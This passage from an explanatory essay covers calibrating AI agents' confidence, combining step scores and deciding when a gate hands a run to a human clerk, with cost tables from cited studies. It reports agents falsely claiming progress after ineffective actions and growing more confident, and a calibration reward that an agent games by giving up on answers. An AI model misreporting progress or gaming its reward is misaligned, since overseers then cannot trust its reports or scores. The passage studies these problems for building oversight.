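The within-run values control for task difficulty but not for elapsed time. The final outcome of a run is fixed, so a run can contain both right and wrong forecasts only if the model changed its forecast. These changes usually helped, raising accuracy by 36 to 59 percentage points on average. Later forecasts were more often right, so a model whose confidence simply rose with time would do well at ranking right forecasts above wrong ones. Comparing several attempts at the same task at the same depth would rule this out, but Yang and colleagues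 did not do this.

Their experiment also shows how a score can rise while a run is going wrong. Models often reported progress after an action that had changed nothing. In all eight models, when the forecast stayed the same, confidence in it rose on average after a false report, though less than after real progress. When a model made a false report and also revised its forecast, predicted completion rose by 31 points on average, while the forecast's accuracy fell by 27. In one run, the robot dropped a piece of bread, and the model inferred from the robot's empty hand that it had eaten the bread.

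### Confidence after using a tool

The kind of tool an agent uses can also change its confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared web search with a code interpreter, which runs a program and returns the result. The study tested a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model without tools, with instructions to use a tool, and after training to use it. The table gives the mean stated confidence on questions that all three versions got wrong.

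| Tool and questions | No tool | Instructed to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, Natural Questions | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| Search, HotpotQA | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| Code, AIME 2024 | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| Code, AIME 2025 | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| Code, MATH-500 | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues suggest that the feedback explains the difference. A faulty program often produces an error message, but a search nearly always returns something, and the model may treat a relevant-looking page as support for its answer. If so, the refund agent could become more confident after looking up the returns policy, even if it read the wrong page.

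This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the tool's effect. Search was tested on factual questions and code on mathematics, where the model's confidence started at about 0.97 and had little room to rise. Code also didn't make the model well calibrated, since its ECE on both AIME competitions was above 0.5 even after additional training for calibration. It is therefore safest to measure the signed gap separately for runs that use different tools.

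The calibration training showed that an agent's forecasts of failure can also look good because the agent causes more failures. One version gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, minus the squared error of the stated confidence. On Natural Questions, this improved ECE from 0.528 to 0.091 and AUROC from 0.600 to 0.941, but accuracy fell from 43% to 22%.

The reward formula makes this possible. If the agent has a 20% chance of answering correctly and states 0.20, its expected reward is 0.20 − 0.16 = 0.04. If it gives a wrong answer and states zero confidence, it gets 0, so the reward gives it almost no incentive to try. Even if a gate ranked this agent's answers perfectly, it could accept at most 22% of them without letting an error through. Xuan and colleagues' preferred reward always scores a right answer higher than a wrong one. It improved ECE only to 0.303 and AUROC only to 0.699, but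 accuracy rose to 45%.

### Combining confidence across a run

An operator who doesn't want to train the agent can combine the confidence scores from its individual steps. Zhang, Choubey and colleagues tested three rules for doing this, and found that the order of the rules when judged by ranking was the opposite of the ECE order given earlier.

| Step confidence used for the run | ECE, ALFWorld | AUROC, ALFWorld | AUROC, WebShop |
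|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.306 | 0.913 | 0.863 |
| Mean | 0.286 | 0.783 | 0.758 |
| Lowest | 0.255 | 0.667 | 0.608 |

A gate with a tuned threshold should therefore use the last confidence, even though it is the worst calibrated in ALFWorld. But these AUROCs come from finished runs. By the last step, an agent has often seen whether its actions worked, so an AUROC of 0.913 may show that the agent recognised a result rather than predicted it. It is weak evidence of whether the same score would be useful halfway through a run.

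No rule for combining steps works for every model. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) scored each action by the probability of its tokens and compared several ways of combining these scores. On customer-service tasks for a simulated telecom company, the first action's score gave an AUROC of 0.61 for GPT-4o-mini but 0.23 for Qwen3.5-9B. The mean over all actions gave 0.38 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.73 for Qwen3.5-9B. Using either model's better rule on the other would therefore have ranked tasks worse than chance. Many of the study's estimates are uncertain by about ±0.10, but these reversals are larger.

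Across five models and four sets of tool-use tasks, asking the model to judge the transcript of its whole run was usually the best low-compute method. Agreement among several runs of the same task often worked better. Bouchard and Chauhan measured agreement using three extra runs, for example by comparing which tools the agent used or by having another model judge whether the outcomes were equivalent. The refund shop could do this only in a simulation, because three extra runs on the live system might issue three extra refunds. Agreement reflects the task as well as the attempt, since an agent tends to be more consistent on some tasks than on others.

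*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) proposes a more structured way to judge a finished run. A language model splits the claim that the agent succeeded into smaller claims, such as "the customer returned the item" and "the agent refunded the right amount", and searches the record of the run for evidence for or against each. A model then assigns a confidence to each claim, and the method multiplies these confidences to get the score. The smaller claims make the score easier for a clerk to check, but like a product of step confidences, it can be wrong when the claims are linked.

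### Learning from complete runs

Holistic Trajectory Calibration, the method by Zhang, Xiong and Wu whose results on three benchmarks appeared earlier, uses 48 features. They describe how confidence changes between steps (19 features), confidence at the first and last steps (14), the stability of confidence (10), and the length of the run and its steps (5). The method needs labelled runs and access to token probabilities, but no change to the agent.

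With all 48 features, AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.79 on the eight individual benchmarks and rose to 0.843 when the researchers pooled seven of them. The five length features alone reached 0.783. The pooled benchmarks range from short factual questions to very hard expert ones, and the agent's success rate differs greatly between them. A score can therefore rank the pooled runs well partly because it reflects which benchmark each question came from, and length is a strong clue to that. An operator whose agent handles only one kind of task should expect an AUROC closer to the single-benchmark values.

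The researchers also trained the score on some benchmarks and applied it to others. The table compares the transferred score with one they trained directly on the target benchmark, using the version that keeps only the most useful features.

| Trained on | Applied to | ECE, transferred | ECE, direct | AUROC, transferred | AUROC, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
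| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |
| Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | Very hard expert questions (HLE) | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.644 |
| Seven benchmarks | GAIA | 0.118 | 0.142 | 0.647 | 0.686 |

Transfer worked between similar kinds of question. When the score was transferred from exam questions to very hard expert ones, it ranked just as well but its calibration became very poor, so a gate could still use it after recalibration or with a newly tuned threshold. On GAIA, training on seven other benchmarks gave better ECE but worse ranking than training on GAIA itself. Zhang, Xiong and Wu call the GAIA result a promising basis for a general reliability layer. The transferred score is a good starting point for an operator with no labelled runs, but an operator with enough labels to tune a threshold would do better with the directly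 trained score.

These tests can't show whether either score would catch a failing attempt at a task the agent can normally do. The seven pooled benchmarks supplied 3,446 runs, about one per question, and Bouchard and Chauhan also scored one run per task. An operator who plans to interrupt runs has to let the agent attempt each test task several times and compare the scores of successful and failed attempts. Many tasks won't allow this comparison because the agent always succeeds or always fails. In Hathidara's ALFWorld test, 20 of 128 tasks had mixed outcomes. At that rate, the operator would need about 640 tasks to get 100 with both successes and failures.

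## When does a correct warning make handing over worthwhile?

A warning can correctly predict a failure and still be useless, because the person who takes over may fail too or may arrive too late to help. The cost rule given earlier for a fallible clerk assumed the same error rate on every request. In practice, a clerk's accuracy varies from case to case, just as the agent's does. If an error costs 50 dollars and a review costs 2, the expected costs for one request are

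- acting: (1 − agent's accuracy) × 50
- handing over: 2 + (1 − clerk's accuracy) × 50

| Agent's accuracy | Clerk's accuracy | Cost of acting | Cost of handing over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 5.00 | 9.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 5.00 | 2.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.95 | 20.00 | 4.50 |

Handing over is worthwhile only if the clerk is more accurate than the agent by more than 2 ÷ 50, or 4 percentage points. No threshold on the agent's confidence can get all three cases right, because two of them have the same confidence, 0.90, but need opposite decisions.

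### Learning to defer

Some methods train a system to make this comparison itself. Let f(x) be the model's answer to case x, m(x) the person's answer, y the right answer, ℓ the loss from an answer and c the cost of asking. Let g(x) be 1 if the system hands the case over and 0 if it acts. The aim is to choose f and g to minimise

E[(1 − g(x)) × ℓ(f(x), y) + g(x) × (ℓ(m(x), y) + c)].

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) sets out this approach, called learning to defer. Earlier work on rejection evaluated the model alone, whereas learning to defer optimises the output of the whole system, including the person's decisions. If the person's expected loss is the same in every case, the best rule is Chow's. Otherwise, the system should hand over wherever the model's expected loss exceeds the person's by more than c, the fixed penalty for handing over, and those may not be the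 cases where the model is least certain. The model's answers to the cases it hands over don't count towards the objective, so training can lower the model's accuracy where people do well in order to raise it where they do badly.

This objective is hard to optimise directly because g is either 0 or 1, so training uses a smoother substitute. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives one that needs only samples of the expert's decisions. Lin and colleagues explain that common substitutes based on confidence can miss the best combination of f and g even with unlimited data. Mozannar and Sontag avoid this by treating "hand over" as one more class the model can choose.

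### The reviewer's accuracy on the same cases

To apply the objective, an operator needs to measure the person's errors on the same cases as the model's. An average is not enough, because the clerk could be right on 95% of the shop's 1,000 requests overall but less often on disputed ones.

| Type | Requests | Agent right | Clerk right | Cost of acting, each | Cost of handing over, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
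| Routine | 600 | 99% | 99% | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| Unusual | 200 | 93% | 98% | 3.50 | 3.00 |
| Disputed | 200 | 60% | 80% | 20.00 | 12.00 |

If the shop assumes the clerk is 95% accurate on every type of request, it estimates that handing over costs 4.50 dollars per request. It then hands over only the disputed requests and expects a total cost of 1,900 dollars. The actual total is 3,400 dollars, because the clerk gets 40 of the 200 disputed requests wrong instead of 10. Handing over the unusual requests as well would lower the total to 3,300 dollars. A gate sends people the hardest cases, so their average accuracy will usually overstate their accuracy on the cases they receive.

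Yu and colleagues prove that handing over a set of cases raises overall accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate on that set than the model. In their river-temperature task, one policy sent 44% of days to review. The model would have been right on 93% of those days, so reviewers had to do better than that to raise overall accuracy. The figure was this high because the policy treated one missed warm day as being as bad as 100 reviews, and so sent days for review even when an error was unlikely. A simulated reviewer with 90% accuracy lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, and one with 95% accuracy raised it to 93.6%. The simulated reviewers were equally accurate on easy and hard days, but real reviewers may not be.

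The shop can measure its clerk's accuracy by having the clerk and the agent independently decide the same sample of requests. It also needs a separate way to establish the right answers, such as a panel of senior staff or later warehouse records, because the clerk would be right by definition if the clerk's own decisions were the labels.

### Models that decide when to escalate

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju test whether a model can decide for itself when to hand over to a human. They use the human decision as the label, so their experiments cannot show when a reviewer would make things worse. The five domains are hotel cancellations, loan approvals, toxic comments, film preferences and moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. The dilemmas were only an additional check, and models escalated 68% to 100% of them.

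In the other four domains, the stated accuracy at which a model escalated half its cases varied even more than the earlier figures of 53% and 91% for the two GPT-5 models. It was 56% for one Qwen3.5 model and 81% for a larger one. It was over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, which means the researchers estimate that both would escalate more than half their cases even at perfect accuracy. An operator who replaces a model can therefore get many more or far fewer handovers without changing any settings.

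Without the stated accuracy, models relied on their own estimates, which were too high in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. The models' average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their average accuracy ranged from 75% to 80%. Overconfidence was not associated with a low threshold. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest estimate of its own accuracy but was still among the models most inclined to escalate.

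The researchers then tried to correct two models' decisions. They set the penalty for an error at four times the penalty for escalating, which makes 75% the right threshold. The table shows how often each model made the choice with the lower penalty.

| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Prompt states the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
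| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on examples of reading the accuracy from the prompt, calculating the expected cost of an error and comparing it with the cost of escalating. The model then chose correctly almost every time, even on film preferences, which were not in its training data. But when the prompt left out the accuracy, the model supplied its own figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and at the same cost ratio it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. Fine-tuning taught the model the arithmetic, which an operator can do in one line of code, but not how to estimate its own accuracy.

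### Equal risk, unequal benefit

As noted earlier, two runs with the same risk of failure can differ in how much a person can still fix. The intervention advantage measures the benefit of stepping in:

advantage = E[U | step in, h] − E[U | continue, h]

Here h is the history of the run so far and U is the value of the outcome after all costs. Suppose the refund agent's risk of failure is 70% at each of two different moments.

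| | Payment prepared but not sent | Payment already sent |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of continuing | 0.70 × 50 = 35 | 0.70 × 50 = 35 |
| Risk of failure if the clerk steps in | 5% | 70% |
| Expected cost of stepping in | 2 + 0.05 × 50 = 4.50 | 2 + 0.70 × 50 = 37 |
| Advantage of stepping in | +30.50 | −2 |

A perfectly calibrated score can be 0.30 at two moments even though human review would be useless at one and very useful at the other. A gate based only on that score must make the same decision at both, so it either triggers the useless review or misses the very useful one.

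Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, measured how often this happens in ALFWorld's household tasks. They replayed each run to a chosen step and tried three actions from there: letting the agent continue, handing over to the simulator's expert planner, and stopping the run. Success scored 1, failure −1 and stopping 0, with small penalties for a handover and for each step. Where the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, handing over was the best action at 46% of points and stopping at 48%. The two kinds of point were mixed throughout that range, so no higher threshold would have separated them.

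The researchers then trained the same kind of predictor on the same features, changing only what it predicted. The table shows the average value the resulting gates lost compared with the best action in hindsight.

| What the predictor learned | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent fails if it continues | 0.513 |
| The value of continuing | 0.451 |
| The advantage of handing over | 0.152 |
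| The value of handing over | 0.094 |
| The values of continuing and of handing over | 0.069 |

The advantage did slightly worse than the value of handing over because it is only the difference between the two options' values, so it can't show when both are bad and the run should stop. Recalibration cut the ECE of the agent's stated confidence from 0.463 to 0.006 but left the gate's loss unchanged at 0.318.

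The improvement depends on how useful the help is. On two sets of questions where the only help was the same model checking its own answer, the researchers' full method reduced the loss by just 0.02 to 0.03. To train such a predictor for human handoff, an operator would also need people to take over test runs at many different points, which is expensive. In one experiment, though, running only a quarter of the additional trials preserved 92% of the gain.

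### Early enough to help

Lin and colleagues describe deciding when to hand over as an optimal-stopping problem. Waiting gives more evidence about whether the agent needs help, but the agent may do something irreversible in the meantime. Invented numbers for the refund agent show this trade-off, assuming the clerk never spoils a run that would have succeeded.

| Time of the warning | Flagged runs that would fail | Failures the clerk can still prevent | Saving per flagged run |
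|---|---|---|---|
| After the agent reads the request | 50% | 90% | 20.50 |
| Just before payment | 80% | 85% | 32.00 |
| After payment | 95% | 5% | 0.38 |

The most accurate warning is the least useful because it comes too late. But a gate can also hand over to a human too soon, since agents often fix their own mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs. Agents corrected 54.8% of their errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks. These corrections typically took two or three steps, but some took up to 78. On the desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 65.9% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 45.6%.

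Even when agents fixed every error, they completed 60% of the tasks. They completed 18% when they fixed only some errors and 21% when they fixed none. Part of this difference may be because errors on easy tasks are easier to fix. Duan and colleagues also trained a predictor to judge, as soon as an error occurred, whether the agent would fail to fix it. The predictor caught 59% to 75% of the errors that agents failed to fix, depending on the model, and about 30% of its alarms were false.

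Nobody intervened in these runs, so the study can't show that waiting leads to better results. But it suggests that a gate should account for the agent's next action as well as its risk of failure. If the refund agent has opened the wrong customer's order, the shop can safely wait two steps to see whether the agent corrects the mistake, unless the next step is the payment.

### Rescued failures and spoiled successes

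An intervention can also turn a success into a failure. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small language model as a critic that watches an agent and predicts failure. Its AUROC was 0.94 on tasks it had not seen in training. When the predicted probability of failure exceeded 0.6, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning that the action might lead to failure. The table gives success rates without the critic and with the best of four variants, each of which paired one of these interventions with raw or recalibrated critic scores.

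| Agent | HotpotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57% → 55% | 19% → 14% | 6% → 9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70% → 70% | 34% → 31% | 15% → 16% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64% → 38% | 47% → 17% | 16% → 17% |

No variant improved any agent on HotpotQA or GAIA, and MiniMax-M2.1 lost more than a third of its successes on both. Most of the gains on ALFWorld were small enough to be due to chance.

To see how an accurate critic can do harm, let p be the share of tasks the agent would fail on its own. Let r be the share of those failures that the intervention rescues, and d the share of the successes that it spoils. The success rate then changes by

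p × r − (1 − p) × d.

This is positive when p × (r + d) > d, so intervention pays only if

p > d ÷ (r + d).

With r = 0.4 and d = 0.1, the agent must fail more than 20% of tasks for intervention to help. With r = 0.2 and d = 0.3, it must fail more than 60%. For an agent that fails 40% of tasks, intervention would raise the success rate by 10 percentage points in the first case and lower it by 10 in the second.

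In one repetition with Qwen-3-8B, the agent alone answered 58 of 100 HotpotQA questions correctly. Intervention spoiled 11 of these and rescued 7 of the other 42, so d was 0.19, r was 0.17 and the break-even failure rate was 53%. The agent's actual failure rate was only 42%, so intervention reduced its correct answers to 54. In one of the spoiled runs, the agent had immediately given the right answer to a question about a Cantonese slang term, "gweilo", but after three interventions it answered in Chinese characters instead of English.

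Vasudev and colleagues found that all the harm on HotpotQA came from interventions in the first two steps of runs that were about to succeed. Intervening equally often but at random steps gave a success rate of 49%, compared with 51% when the critic chose the steps, so the critic's accuracy helped very little. Even if the system had intervened only in runs that would otherwise fail, the success rate on HotpotQA would have risen by 4 to 8 percentage points. Running the agent twice and always choosing the better result would have raised it by 7 to 11.

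They recommend estimating p, r and d from a pilot of at least 50 tasks. In their ALFWorld pilot, the break-even failure rate was 82% and the actual rate was 89%, which correctly predicted a small gain. But an agent that succeeds on 11% of tasks has only five or six successes in 50, so a pilot of that size can measure d only roughly. Some of the published counts also conflict with the results. For GLM-4.7 on HotpotQA and GAIA, the counts are 58 rescues and 13 spoiled successes, which would mean a clear gain, but its success rate rose on neither benchmark. The rule's arithmetic is sound, but an operator should measure r and d instead of using published values.

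All of these interventions were automated, and the agent always stayed in charge. A person who takes over completely might rescue far more failures than a generic warning does, or might misunderstand a half-finished run and spoil it. The experiment can't settle this, but the rule still applies. For a clerk, r is the share of the agent's would-be failures that the clerk gets right, and d is the share of its would-be successes that the clerk gets wrong. If the clerk reviews every case in a group, the review cost raises the break-even point to

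p > (d + cost of review ÷ cost of error) ÷ (r + d).

At the shop's costs, this raises the two earlier thresholds from 20% to 28% and from 60% to 68%. A clerk who is right 95% of the time, whatever the agent would have done, has r = 0.95 and d = 0.05. Handing over to that clerk is worthwhile when the risk of failure is above 9%.

### Limited reviewer capacity

A review also takes time that the clerk could spend on another request. Yu and colleagues show that when the shop can do only a fixed number of reviews, it should choose the cases with the largest expected saving, which may not be those with the lowest confidence. Suppose the agent is right on 60% of one kind of request and the clerk on 65%. Handing over saves 20 − 19.50 = 0.50 dollars. On another kind, the agent is right 85% of the time and the clerk 99%, so handing over saves 7.50 − 2.50 = 5 dollars. A gate that ranked by confidence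 would send the clerk the first kind, even though handing over the second saves more. When the shop reviews the most valuable cases first, each additional review saves less, so it can decide whether to hire another clerk by comparing the savings from the extra reviews with the wages.

Requests can also pile up. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, prove that the best threshold falls as the queue grows. If each customer's wait costs the shop 0.50 dollars per review ahead of them, a request that joins a queue of b others costs 2 + 0.50 × b to hand over. Assuming that the clerk is always right and no more requests arrive, the threshold is

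1 − (2 + 0.50 × b) ÷ 50.

It is 0.96 with an empty queue and 0.80 with 16 requests waiting. If more requests are on the way, it falls faster, because each handover also delays the customers who come later.

As in the shop, their system gets labels only for the cases it hands over, and only after the review. A few lucky results can make one confidence level look safe. The gate then accepts every case at that level and never gets the labels that would correct the mistake. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by judging each level by a lower confidence limit on its accuracy, so the gate keeps handing cases over until there is enough evidence.

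They tested the method on simulated queues of mathematics and medical questions, using agreement among 20 sampled answers as the confidence score. On the medical questions, the better of two models was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 answers agreed. A gate that treated the score as the probability of a correct answer had at least 20 times the avoidable cost of their best learning method. That gate did much better on the mathematics questions, where the score was more informative. The tests assume that experts never err and that the mix of questions stays the same, so the shop would still need random audits.

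### The total cost of a gate

These considerations come together in one measure:

total cost = cost of error × (agent's errors + clerk's errors) + cost of review × handovers.

If customers have to wait, the shop should add the cost of waiting. It can then compare the gate with always acting, always handing over, and handing over as many randomly chosen cases as the gate does. The table makes this comparison for the 1,000 requests and the fallible clerk above.

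| Policy | Handovers | Agent's errors | Clerk's errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 0 | 100 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Always hand over | 1,000 | 0 | 50 | 4,500 |
| Hand over 40% at random | 400 | 60 | 20 | 4,800 |
| Gate at 0.96 | 400 | 6 | 44 | 3,300 |

Handing over requests at random shows how much of the saving comes from the clerk and how much from the score. Sending 400 random requests to the clerk saves 200 dollars compared with always acting, and using the score to choose them saves another 1,500. With a perfect clerk, the same gate would have cost 1,100 dollars, so most of the remaining cost comes from the clerk's errors, which a better confidence score would not remove.

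Yu and colleagues' river study shows why other measures can't replace total cost. In the study, one review costs one unit, and the reviewer is always right.

| Policy | Days reviewed | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Always act, with the warning level adjusted to the costs | 0% | 0.596 |
| Always review | 100% | 1.000 |
| Chow's rule on the model's confidence | 31.0% | 0.416 |
| Learned predictor of the model's errors | 44.0% | 0.567 |
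| Hand-designed rule | 74.8% | 1.244 |

The hand-designed rule caught 93.2% of the model's errors, more than any other policy, yet it cost more than reviewing every day. The learned predictor ranked errors better than confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.869, but it cost more than Chow's rule. It cost only slightly less than a fully automatic system that predicted a warm day whenever the risk of missing one was too high. Comparing a gate only with an unadjusted model would have hidden how small this advantage was, because that model cost about 2.6 a day.

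Stability can't replace total cost as a measure either. *Stable Decision Routing in Agentic Financial AI via Self-Reported Uncertainty Signals* compares ways to route 300 synthetic credit applications, and keeps the comparison fair by using similar review rates. It reports that when the applications were altered, routing by a language model's stated uncertainty changed 69% fewer decisions than routing by simple rules. But a gate can be stable without being useful, because one that hands over everything never changes its decision.

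Zhang and colleagues made most of these comparisons for agents partway through a task. They ran 300 new ALFWorld tasks in which a stronger model, GPT-5.4, took over instead of a person.

| Policy | Handovers | Tasks stopped | Successes | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always continue | 0% | 0% | 24% | −0.719 |
| Always hand over | 100% | 0% | 40% | −0.391 |
| Always stop at once | 0% | 100% | 0% | −0.010 |
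| Gate trained to predict failure | 48% | 27% | 37% | −0.146 |
| Gate trained on the results of each action | 35% | 28% | 45% | +0.020 |

The study did not test a random policy, but we can estimate from its figures that choosing an action for each task at random at the start, in the same proportions as either gate, would have given an average value of about −0.4. Both gates did much better. The gate trained on the results of each action also succeeded more often than GPT-5.4 did when it took over every task, probably because the weaker agent could solve some tasks that GPT-5.4 could not. Yet the gate's average value was only 0.03 above that of stopping every task immediately, because a failure subtracted as much value as a success added.
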